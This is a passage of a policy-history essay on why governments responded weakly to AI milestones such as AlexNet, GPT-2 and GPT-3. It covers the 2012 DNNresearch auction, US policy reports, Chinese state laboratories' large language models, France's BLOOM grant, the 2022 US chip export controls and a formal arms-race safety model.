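As of December 2026, the years he gave for a government project have not begun, so the forecast's main claim cannot yet be judged. The period he gave for a change of mood in Washington has begun, but that claim is hard to score because he set no measure for it. New regulations or worried speeches would fit a change of mood without amounting to the project he predicted, which belongs on the top rung of the ladder.

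### Measuring a shock before the response

The shock view risks being circular. If Sputnik counts as a shock because the United States responded, and GPT-3 does not because nobody did, then saying "there was no shock" only repeats that there was no response. Birkland acknowledges this difficulty, calling his theory "entirely retrodictive" because nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects appear. His empirical work partly avoids the circularity by measuring an event's size separately, through deaths, property damage and the number of people it might affect.

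AI milestones rarely cause casualties, so observers need other ways to measure public shock. They must be able to measure it before any government acts and without looking at what officials do. Three measures meet this standard, though each has flaws.

**Press coverage** is the easiest sign of shock to count. DeLeo and colleagues tallied *New York Times* stories that named a disease in the headline or opening paragraphs, and separately counted entries in the *Congressional Record*. Only the newspaper count can measure shock, because a speech in Congress is already a response, even if it is the lowest level of response. The newspaper count should also stop after a few days, before it includes many stories about politicians' reactions. The choice of newspaper matters too. The *New York Times* gave Sputnik a three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three.

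Audience size shows whether an event reached people outside the specialist world. One survey found that 95% of Americans had heard of Sputnik, although after two months only an estimated 4% had seen either of the first two satellites. AlphaGo's 2016 match drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers, according to the investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee. However, a large audience may simply be enjoying a spectacle, and in 1957 Washington paid more attention to newspapers than to public opinion.

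**A named national loser** is the measure closest to the idea of a visible defeat. An event meets it if reports in the first days identify a country that the event has beaten or humiliated. Sputnik easily meets it. On 17 October 1957, months before the laws on NASA and education, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance. The GPT-3 paper had no obvious loser except perhaps other laboratories.

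Measures like these make the shock view testable. If events with high scores regularly draw no response, a public shock is not sufficient to provoke one. GPT-2 is a useful test of this because it received unusually heavy press coverage. A shock is not necessary if governments respond strongly to events with low scores, as Japan's Fifth Generation project already suggests, since rivals responded to it when it was still only a plan.

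In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern called Sputnik moments "impossible to predict". According to Gwern, nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw ChatGPT's popularity, because it was only a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page. Gwern thought that ordinary people do not know in advance what will convince them, and that it might have taken a later model to convince them.

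Although public shocks are unpredictable, the explanation is not circular, because observers can measure a shock before rivals respond to it. They could have counted ChatGPT's users, for example, before its rivals changed their plans. Gwern's point is a bigger problem for forecasting with the shock view, because someone who carefully studies what a new model can do may still learn very little about whether the public will care.

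## The view that too little was at stake: AlexNet

The third explanation for the muted response is that firms and governments respond when a result affects their income or security. A company may act on a result long before the public has heard of it if the result affects what the company sells. The early AI milestones affected the income of a few technology companies years before they affected the security of any state, so V, in the rule set out earlier, was low for governments. A minister who fully believed the results in the AlexNet paper could still have seen no reason to spend money on image classification.

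AlexNet is the best case for the view that too little was at stake. Companies were bidding millions of dollars for its makers within months, while the White House took more than three years to form a committee on AI.

### Why the gap mattered

In the 2012 contest, AlexNet failed to include the right label among its five guesses for about 15% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

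No earlier contest had produced a gain like AlexNet's in 2012. The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner, and according to Understanding AI, Fei-Fei Li, who created the contest, had begun to wonder whether ImageNet had failed. Both earlier winners used support vector machines, which many researchers then preferred to neural networks, so specialists could see that the 2012 gain came from a change of method.

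*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) describes a Swiss network called DanNet, which was also trained on graphics cards. It won four image-recognition contests in 2011 but had little effect on the field, because those contests used much smaller collections of pictures. Even AlexNet did not convince veteran vision researchers when Alex Krizhevsky presented it in Florence in October 2012. But neural networks went from appearing in almost none of the leading computer vision papers before AlexNet to almost all of them afterwards.

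For a company, the result also looked cheap to exploit. Krizhevsky had trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Geoffrey Hinton's students in Toronto had already applied the same approach successfully to speech. Markoff (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that deep learning, the name for neural networks with many layers, was already used in Apple's voice assistant Siri and in Google's Street View. A technology company could easily think of products that this skill would improve. The scarce resource was people who knew how to make such networks work, and three of the best were available.

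### The auction

Days after the paper appeared, Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese search company Baidu, told its leaders to recruit Hinton as fast as they could. In *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, Metz (2021) reports that Baidu then offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to work there for a few years. Hinton asked if he could seek other offers first, and Baidu agreed. He then founded a company, DNNresearch, with three employees and no products, because he realised that technology firms would pay far more to buy a company than to hire academics.

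Hinton held the auction in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where the field's main conference was meeting. The four bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a little-known London startup. They bid by email, and Hinton did not tell them who the others were. After each bid, the companies had an hour to raise it by at least $1 million. If nobody did, the auction ended.

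DeepMind could offer only shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google. He cared more about finding the right home for the research than about getting a few million dollars more. The final bids rose by a million at a time with only two companies left, so both were presumably willing to pay at least $43 million, and as far as anyone knows, neither had reached its limit.

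The price rose to nearly four times Baidu's first offer during those days, although nobody learned anything new about image recognition. The bidders did learn that other rich companies badly wanted the same three people. Yu thought the experience had persuaded Baidu's leaders to share his view of deep learning, and in January 2013 the company set up an institute devoted to it. The timing fits Yu's account, but Baidu had already offered $12 million and may have been planning an institute anyway.

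Stakes alone do not explain how much each firm bid. Microsoft considered Google its biggest rival but gave up at half the final price, and DeepMind lacked cash. Still, the bidding fits the view that too little was at stake well, because all four bidders were technology firms and no government tried to hire the team. Google's alarm over ChatGPT in 2022 also fits, because a rival's product then threatened its search business.

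### Washington from 2012 to 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts unclassified US federal spending on research into AI-related technologies at about $1.1 billion in 2015, 25 times what Google paid for DNNresearch. The preliminary figure for 2016 was $1.2 billion. This was an ordinary research budget growing at an ordinary rate, with no sign that AlexNet had made AI a priority.

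The council, which coordinates science policy across the government, announced a subcommittee on machine learning and AI on 3 May 2016, three and a half years after the Florence presentation. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency all had seats on it. In October 2016 the council published the report together with *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). On the ladder of responses this is a strategy paper. In its covering letter for the plan, the council even assured agencies that they would keep setting their own research agendas within their existing budgets.

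In these documents, officials called AI transformative, recommended a steady increase in research spending, and advised the government to watch for milestones in other countries. But they expected private companies to be "the main engine of progress on AI", and they wanted federal money to go to work that companies would neglect, such as long-term basic research. This reasoning concerns s in the rule, the share of the stake that a response would secure. If Google is going to build better image recognition anyway, a federal programme to build it adds little, however valuable image recognition may be.

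The same report contains better evidence for the stakes view. In January 2016 the Department of Transportation proposed spending $3.9 billion over ten years on automated and connected vehicles. Road accidents killed tens of thousands of Americans a year, and the National Science and Technology Council said one purpose of the money was to keep the American lead in the technology. Officials therefore asked for a large sum for a use of AI that affected both lives and a major industry. But this was only a budget request, and part of it was for cars that exchange signals with one another, which does not require anything like AlexNet.

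The 2016 plan also compared countries by the number of journal articles that mentioned deep learning. The total had grown sixfold between 2013 and 2015, and the United States no longer published the most. It had also lost the lead in articles cited at least once. The South China Morning Post identified China as the country that had overtaken it. The count is rough because it came from a search for the phrases "deep learning" and "deep neural net", a single citation is a low bar for quality, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, as the AlexNet team did. Still, it suggests that many Chinese scientists had taken up the method well before the Chinese state adopted its national AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

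Venture investors also quadrupled their funding of AI startups between 2013 and 2014. So researchers and companies were busy in the years when governments appeared idle.

AlphaGo is a more obvious prompt than AlexNet for the subcommittee of May 2016. The National Science and Technology Council announced the subcommittee seven weeks after AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, had beaten a champion Go player. The council's research plan also lists milestones, defined as the first time a machine did better than people at some task, and it places image recognition under 2015. By that standard AlexNet was not a milestone, even though it had shown specialists which method to use.

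### Defence interest before AlexNet

Part of the American government had been interested in neural networks for decades. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that began as ARPA after Sputnik, funded a study of them in 1987 and an eight-year research programme that began in 1988 (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020, *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*). Funding then declined along with the method's reputation.

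DARPA returned to the subject before AlexNet. Alspector and Dietterich date its Deep Learning programme to 2009, and DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) dates it to 2010. Military analysts were collecting more images, text and sensor data than they could examine, and the agency hoped layered networks could do some of this work, particularly in surveillance and in understanding text. It wanted networks to learn mostly from unlabelled data, whereas AlexNet needed more than a million labelled photographs. So DARPA had backed the right family of methods, but not quite the version that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Alspector and Dietterich write that the investment paid off after that result.

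DARPA, a US defence agency, saw a security stake in deep learning two or three years before AlexNet, so it is hard to maintain that governments saw none. DARPA also had less reason than others to react visibly in 2012, since it was already paying for such research.

But DARPA was interested as a funder of basic science, and its interest didn't spread far. NITRD's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)*, a federal budget page, records that the agency's request for networking and computing research fell from $489 million for 2012 to $462 million for 2013. Programmes on machine reading and reasoning were ending, while spending on cyber security rose by $24 million because the Defense Department considered it a high priority. The agency drew up that request before the 2012 contest, so it wasn't a reaction to AlexNet, but it does indicate which part of computing the Pentagon thought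 urgent at the time.

Classified spending is another gap in the record. The $1.1 billion figure leaves it out, and intelligence agencies have obvious uses for software that sorts images. "Four years of silence" is therefore too strong a description of the American response. The public record supports only the narrower claim that AlexNet did not visibly change the government's priorities.

### When states adopt a military innovation

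Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military innovation was discussed earlier, offers a reason why a state can have a security stake in a technology for years without acting on it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he distinguishes a technology's invention from its "demonstration point", when other states can see what it does in military use. Aircraft carriers existed from 1918, but how much they mattered wasn't settled until the Pacific battles of the Second World War. Before then, a navy could know all about carriers and still reasonably doubt that they were worth the money.

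After that point, a state's response depends on the two requirements described earlier, money and organisational change. The expense depends partly on whether the state can share it with civilian industry, and the organisational change on how far the armed forces must alter their routines, training and career paths. Horowitz expects this change to be easier for forces that spend money on experiments, define their purpose broadly and have not had long to become set in their ways. A state that can't meet either requirement may try to counter the innovation or ally itself with a state that has it.

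AlexNet had a demonstration point for companies, because labelling photographs was close to something they already sold, but it had none for armies. Nobody had used it to find a tank or guide a missile, and its 1,000 categories came from a list of everyday nouns. On Horowitz's account, we should expect the lack of a military response in 2012, even from officials who had read the paper.

The theory also makes a prediction that fits the stakes view less well. AlexNet's hardware was two video-game cards, so money was no obstacle to an army that wanted to experiment. The organisational demands were much greater, since an army would have needed engineers whom Google was also trying to hire, large collections of labelled military images, and commanders prepared to rely on the output. If those were the real obstacles, higher stakes would not have produced a quick response, because armed forces would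 have wanted the technology but struggled to absorb it.

### What a state does when it learns the size of the gap

A government's stake also depends on where it stands relative to its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues work this out formally for two states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. Their model has four parts:

1. **Capability.** Each state i has a research capability x_i, which depends on things like the size of its economy and which it can't change during the race.
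2. **Safety.** Each state chooses a level of safety s_i between 0 and 1. If it wins, the technology works with probability s_i and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s_i. Safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is k_i = x_i − s_i.
3. **Winning.** The state with the better performance is more likely to win, according to the formula below.
4. **Payoffs.** Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

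The probability that state i beats state j is

P = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where m is the race's "decisiveness". At m = 0 the winner is a matter of luck. When m is very large, the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory.

When m is very large and both states can see the gap Δ between the leader's capability and the laggard's, the laggard can overtake a leader that chooses safety s only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − η)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ > (1 − η)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/η. The leader therefore raises its safety only to Δ/η, because above that level the laggard would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

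With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leader be completely safe. At a gap of 0.45, the leader's safety falls to 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. At a gap of 0.09, the chance of disaster is 90%. The closer each side finds its rival to be, the less care it takes over safety.

The model fixes both states' budgets and puts them in the race from the start, so "competing less" means giving up less safety for speed, not spending less. Most of the change comes from the leader. In the example, the leader's safety rises from 0.1 to 1 as the gap widens from 0.09 to 0.9, while the laggard's rises only from 0.01 to 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest extending the model so that states choose their spending and may stay out of the race, which would be closer to a government's situation in 2012.

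The result also depends on m and on what states know about each other's capabilities. When each state knows only its own capability, weak states cut corners because they suspect they are behind. Making capabilities public is therefore usually safer, except in very decisive races. In one of the paper's simulations, with η at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once m exceeds about 6.

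The paper's historical cases illustrate its logic without really testing it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues classified them already knowing the outcomes. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building faster, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By the paper's logic, a large known gap should have discouraged the United States, but Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of private information because the Soviets never proved their claim. They class Sputnik as a public demonstration between close rivals and say it surprised American policymakers, which is hard to reconcile with intelligence estimates that had predicted a launch by the end of 1957.

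Of the model's parts, decisiveness (m) bears most directly on AlexNet. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that scientists were still publishing on nuclear fission around 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Secrecy and heavy spending followed as that uncertainty shrank. In 2012 nobody could say how a lead in labelling photographs would become a lead in national power, so m was low and a government had little reason to hurry. AlexNet didn't reveal a gap between states either. It came from a Canadian university, an American company bought the team, and a Chinese company came within a bid or so of buying the team instead.

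### Whether stakes are only beliefs

The main objection to the stakes view is that people can respond only to what they think is at stake, which depends on where they expect a result to lead. An official who dismissed AlexNet because it "only" sorted photographs was in effect predicting that the method would not go much further. The stakes view therefore seems to be the same as the disbelief view.

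Nvidia, which made AlexNet's graphics cards, had a large stake in deep learning but didn't act on it in 2009 because it didn't know about it. That year Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then wrote to ask for a free one, and the company refused. According to Understanding AI, the market valued Nvidia at less than $10 billion in 2012 and at more than $3 trillion twelve years later, mostly because of demand from AI. Few firms have ever had a larger stake in a research programme. Baidu is another example, since its leaders' opinion of deep learning was different after the auction even though the company's business was the same.

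The rule makes the objection precise. Suppose one official is 90% sure that a result will lead to further advances but values them at only 10, and another is 9% sure but values them at 100. The expected value is 9 in both cases. If a response would secure a fifth of that value and costs 5, its expected return is 1.8, so neither official acts. An observer couldn't tell from their inaction which official held which view.

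The two officials respond differently to new evidence. If further results make both certain of the ability, the second official's expected return rises to 20, and that official acts. The first official's expected return can never exceed 2, however strong the proof, so that official needs a more valuable use to act.

Evidence accumulated between 2012 and 2016. Networks learned to play Atari games and, according to the plan, passed human performance in image recognition and in speech recognition in 2015. Governments still did little about AI in general, but American officials asked for billions for self-driving cars. That response looks more like the first official's than the second's. The comparison is imperfect because many officials may not have been following the research, and those who were could leave the work to industry.

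The objection is stronger for artificial general intelligence. The White House report's covering letter said that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. Officials who agreed left out the largest stake because they did not think it was near. They were weighing the value of better cars, medical software and image analysis, and it was reasonable to let companies lead on those uses.

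## The view that governments did respond to GPT-3, late and quietly

The first three explanations assume that governments did little about GPT-3. The fourth is that governments seemed inactive partly because observers were looking for a new Manhattan Project and overlooked several states' responses, which were small, slow or partly hidden.

The main evidence comes from China, where state laboratories were building large language models within months of the GPT-3 paper. France gave public computing time to another such model. The United States cut off China's supply of advanced chips in October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT's release. In each case, it is hard to establish how much GPT-3 influenced the decision.

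### China's state laboratories

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, and interviewed researchers at the leading laboratories. They found the Chinese government much more involved than Western governments, often bringing firms and universities together and paying for compute. Three state-sponsored laboratories played a large part:

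- **Zhejiang Lab**, in Hangzhou, which the provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba set up in September 2017.
- **Peng Cheng Lab**, in Shenzhen, which opened in March 2018 as part of a regional development plan.
- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)**, which dates from November 2018 and has the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing authorities as sponsors.

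Ding and Xiao list at least one of the three laboratories among the developers of 11 of the 26 models. They also see a change in how China funds research. The state had usually awarded grants through its natural science foundation, but these laboratories gathered money, staff and machines in one place, which suits models too expensive for a single professor.

BAAI's main project was WuDao, a family of models led by Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (Thompson, 2022) reproduces a podcast interview, apparently from 2021, in which Tang dated the project's official start to late September or early October 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper. Tang described a three-stage plan that began with "we follow GPT-3 and follow DALL-E" and would end, he hoped, with the best models anywhere. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, appeared in January 2021, so Tang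 must have decided on part of this plan after the work began.

The first WuDao language model came out on 1 December 2020. *CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2020), the report on that model, begins with GPT-3 and explains that it was of limited use to the team because about 93% of the words in its training text were English and OpenAI had not released its parameters. By the launch of WuDao 1.0 in March 2021, according to Synced, more than 100 scientists had contributed to four models, including one for images and one for biological molecules.

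Peng Cheng Lab followed in April 2021 with PanGu-α, which had 207 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The lab's *PanGu-α Introduction* says the lab led a joint team that trained the model on the lab's computing platform. The platform used 2,048 Huawei processors, and Huawei researchers were on the team. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gave the same two reasons for the project as the WuDao researchers had: the limited access to GPT-3 and its mainly English text.

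Naming a famous rival is easy and may help researchers get funding, so an introduction that mentions GPT-3 is weak evidence by itself. It is more persuasive together with Tang's dates and his account of the plan.

These complaints about access suggest that Chinese researchers wanted their own large model partly because they were shut out of GPT-3, and not only because they had seen what it could do. OpenAI did not offer its API in China, and Tang said his team could not compare WuDao with GPT-3 because it could not get access. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who warned that such restrictions might become a "technological blockade" and likened the development of large models to "an arms race in AI".

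### How large the Chinese models really were

Parameter counts make some of these models look like GPT-3's equals or superiors. They can mislead badly, because training compute also depends on how much text a model processes. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. For GPT-3, which processed 300 billion tokens, the formula gives roughly the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP mentioned earlier.

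The PanGu-α team stopped training its largest model after 40 billion tokens. The formula puts the training compute at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or a sixth of GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao estimate about a fifth. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, noted that the team had collected 1.1 terabytes of text, against 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, but had trained on far fewer tokens (Clark, 2021). Ding and Xiao attribute the early stop to limited compute.

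The table uses Ding and Xiao's figures for four of the models.

| Model | Date | Main developers | Parameters | Training compute compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM (first WuDao language model) | December 2020 | BAAI, Tsinghua University | 2.6 billion | Nearly 500 times less |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Peng Cheng Lab, Huawei and others | 207 billion | About a fifth |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | Alibaba | 10 trillion | About 57 times less |
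| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur, a company | 245 billion | 1.1 to 1.3 times as much |

Training CPM took about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and ran for two weeks on 64 Nvidia processors, or about 21,500 processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour, a normal cloud price then, that comes to roughly $65,000, which a university department could pay without government approval.

M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a 57th of the compute. It was a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many specialised parts, in which a small gating network sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Most parameters are therefore idle at any moment and add little to the compute needed for training.

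WuDao 2.0, which BAAI announced in June 2021, relied on the same technique. BAAI said it had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao consider it overhyped. It was a series of separate models, no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter one, and its test scores were not necessarily comparable with GPT-3's. Tang said in the interview that the team had even started training a model with 100 trillion parameters to prove that it could be done, but had stopped long before training was complete.

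Little of this was secret. Although VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* described the PanGu-α researchers as having "quietly detailed" their model, BAAI presented WuDao 2.0 at its annual conference. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported that BAAI's senior members could hardly speak for five minutes there without mentioning OpenAI. The headlines made the Chinese response look larger than it was, but an observer who ignored them would have missed it. Learning the compute figures required reading the technical reports.

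Yuan 1.0 matched GPT-3's training compute within a year and a half, using 2,128 processors, so at least one Chinese company could assemble the hardware. This complicates the claim that China lacked the means. Tang nevertheless told his interviewer that China did not have powerful chips, and the available hardware came mostly from an American supplier, Nvidia. Only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported training without Nvidia's chips.

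### A new programme or a redirected one

GPT-3 did not bring about the three laboratories or their budgets. All three were at least a year and a half old when the GPT-3 paper appeared. VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* puts the Beijing government's funding of BAAI at 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) in 2018 and 2019 alone, and a city official promised in 2019 that the support would continue. China's national AI plan was older than the laboratories.

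BAAI might have built large language models in 2020 and 2021 even without GPT-3. Tang said he thought of WuDao in 2018. His 2023 lecture slides, *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive Intelligence in the Age of Large Models"), present his work on large models as part of a five-year plan that began in 2019. In a 2026 interview that appears in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang, the chairman of BAAI, dated the field's turning point to the first GPT model in 2018.

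All of these are recollections, and the leaders of a prominent project have a reason to say they saw the trend early. The diagram on Tang's slide includes models from 2022 and 2023, so it cannot be an unaltered record of what he planned in 2019. But the claim is plausible, because Chinese researchers were already working in this area. The CPM report cites several earlier Chinese language models and describes them as too small.

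The evidence fits redirection best. GPT-3 gave a target and a starting date to an organisation that already had money, staff and an interest in the subject. Huang's account explains how BAAI could respond quickly. He said that a professor may need a year to raise funds for a large system and that companies prefer to wait until someone else has proved that an approach works, whereas BAAI has stable funding and can start once its own people agree.

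Under the rule set out earlier, such an institution has a low C for a first attempt, and it does not need a public shock to get a minister's attention. WuDao is therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders thought of GPT-3.

### France's three million euros

The clearest European case is BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. BigScience, a research collaboration, trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that the compute came from a French public grant worth an estimated €3 million, through the supercomputing agency GENCI and the national computing centre IDRIS.

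BigScience began with talks in early 2021 between the two French bodies and Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face. In February it applied for 5 million processor-hours on the public supercomputer Jean Zay, more than 200 times as many as the first WuDao language model used. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* also lists the French research ministry among the project's supporters.

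France therefore spent public money on a model of GPT-3's size, and committed to it within about a year of the paper. But the initiative came from researchers. The state contributed time on a machine that IDRIS had installed in 2019 and enlarged in 2020, according to BigScience's *Short history*. Le Scao and colleagues wanted to open up a technology that a few rich organisations controlled, and they say little about national competition. More participants came from the United States than from any other country, which suggests that the project was not a French effort to catch up with the Americans. On the ladder of responses, this was imitation by researchers with government support.

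Language was a motive in France, as it had been in China. According to VentureBeat, Clark thinks countries care about these models because each one reflects the culture in its training data. He called the spread of GPT-3-style systems "model diffusion", and VentureBeat's other examples include the Russian bank Sberbank and the South Korean company Naver. A government can want a model that writes well in its own language without believing that larger models will change the balance of power.

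The French state spent much more after ChatGPT's release. According to CNRS, GENCI received €40 million in connection with President Macron's June 2023 announcement on "sovereign" generative AI, about thirteen times the estimated value of the BLOOM grant.

### Washington before ChatGPT

The American evidence concerns a commission's report and a set of export controls. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, two years before GPT-3, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its final report appeared in March 2021. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists the main recommendations:

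- more federal money for AI research
- a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI
- closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies
- tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment

According to VentureBeat, Schmidt told CNN that month that the situation was "a national emergency". He wanted the US government to double its AI research budget every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but Congress never approved anything close to that.

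There is little evidence connecting GPT-3 to the commission's report, despite the timing. Transformer mentions GPT-3 as background, at a time when policymakers were paying more attention to AI's growing abilities. But the commission's warning that it quotes is about "China's plans, resources and progress", and it traces American fears of an AI race to China's 2017 plan. The commission already had its mandate and a rival in China, so it would probably have written an alarmed report without GPT-3.

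The export controls of 7 October 2022 are a more important case. The US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, citing China's use of such technology for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. The rule covered processors that combined high performance with fast links to other processors. Fast links matter a great deal for training one model on thousands of chips, as the PanGu-α team had done, but they also matter for supercomputers that simulate weapons, which the controls covered too. The rule's design is consistent with officials taking scaling seriously, but officials who did not could have written the same rule.

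The people involved provide a closer link. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traces the controls to a small group with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and to the White House science office. The group included Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission. Buchanan certainly knew about GPT-3, since he was the lead author of a May 2021 CSET study on how it might write disinformation. That study was about propaganda, though, and his knowledge of GPT-3 doesn't show that the model prompted the export controls.

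Transformer quotes no official as saying that GPT-3 or the scaling laws prompted the controls. Such a statement would be much better evidence. The article does attribute the Biden administration's China policy partly to worries about artificial general intelligence, but it says key officials became increasingly concerned after ChatGPT, when the first controls were already in force. The article is also an argument that industry and its allies exaggerated the race with China. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET.

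If scaling did influence the controls, they are the best example for this view, because the government took a large and costly step before any public shock. They would also differ from the responses described so far. The United States was already ahead and tried to deny its rival the means to catch up, which in the rule lowers s and raises C for China. For now, the record supports only the weaker claim that at least one official close to the policy had studied GPT-3.

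### How to observe a non-event

Whether governments responded to GPT-3 depends largely on what counts as a response. China responded within about six months if imitation by a state-funded laboratory is enough, but no government did if only a crash programme counts. It is safest to choose a standard before looking at the record and apply it to every milestone, since a generous standard for GPT-3 and a strict one for AlexNet would create a false difference between them.

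The delay before each response causes a second difficulty. CPM followed the GPT-3 paper by six months, the BLOOM application by about nine and the chip controls by 28. Counting only early responses favours researchers, who can start at once, over governments, which have to draft rules and pass budgets. But including later responses makes it harder to rule out other causes. Between May 2020 and October 2022, several laboratories published larger models, the world ran short of chips, and relations between the United States and China worsened. Any of these could have contributed to the controls.

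Even if spending rises soon after a milestone, it may only be continuing a trend. The milestone's effect is the difference between what a government did and what it would have done otherwise, and only what it did is on record. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, or about 31% a year. The Pentagon made the first request before the release of GPT-3 and the last after the release of ChatGPT. The two totals don't show how much of the growth either model caused.

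A change in what an institution funds is easier to attribute to GPT-3 than a change in how much it spends. BAAI already had a budget, so the evidence of a response is that it started a new project, WuDao, to follow GPT-3 four months after the paper. Testimony from close to the time also helps. Tang's interview, roughly a year after WuDao began, is better evidence than slides and interviews from after ChatGPT, when people already knew which approach had won.

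Then there is secrecy. Suppose an observer thinks beforehand that a government is as likely as not to respond, and that a response of a certain size would become public with probability d. If nothing becomes public, the chance that the government has responded secretly is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

A crash programme needs thousands of processors and hundreds of specialists, so d, the chance that it would have become public, might be 0.9. Years without news would then lower the probability of such a programme from 50% to 9%. For a small classified study, d might be 0.3, and the same silence would lower the probability from 50% only to 41%. These numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on their exact values. A lack of news is much stronger evidence against a crash programme than against a modest response.

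### Far short of a crash programme

A sceptic can accept all the evidence above and still call the response muted. A few laboratories copied GPT-3, one government lent a computer, and another restricted chip sales for reasons that may have had little to do with language models, but none of this amounted to a crash programme. Transformer found in 2026 that the Chinese government had still made no concerted move to centralise compute, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build artificial general intelligence.

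Defenders of the view reply that governments did what their means allowed. This defense is more convincing about chips and engineers than about money. At Gwern's estimate of $5 million for GPT-3, BAAI's funding for 2018 and 2019 would have paid for about ten such training runs. The academy also had to support research in many other fields, so it could not have spent everything on one model. But its first language model needed computing time worth perhaps a thousandth of the two-year grant, so a shortage of money does not explain why it started so small.

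Tang did not think the work since 2020 had closed the gap. In the 2023 slides he wrote that the appearance of ChatGPT showed Chinese research on large models was still a generation behind, and he set a goal of catching up with OpenAI in the next year.

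## GPT-2 and whether publicity is enough

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without a press campaign, so its reception can't show whether publicity would have made governments act. GPT-2 is a better test because when OpenAI announced it fifteen months earlier, it warned the public that the full version might be dangerous. If rivals lacked only a reason to pay attention, they should have responded more strongly to GPT-2 than to GPT-3.

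### The staged release

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with 42 members of the AI research community, including OpenAI staff. A senior employee recalled that people who tried GPT-2 in 2018 urged the company not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it to write fake news about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and the quality alarmed his colleagues. In January 2019, Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar design. OpenAI's staff concluded that other laboratories would soon publish such models, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

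On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said people might use large models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news, spam and impersonations. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

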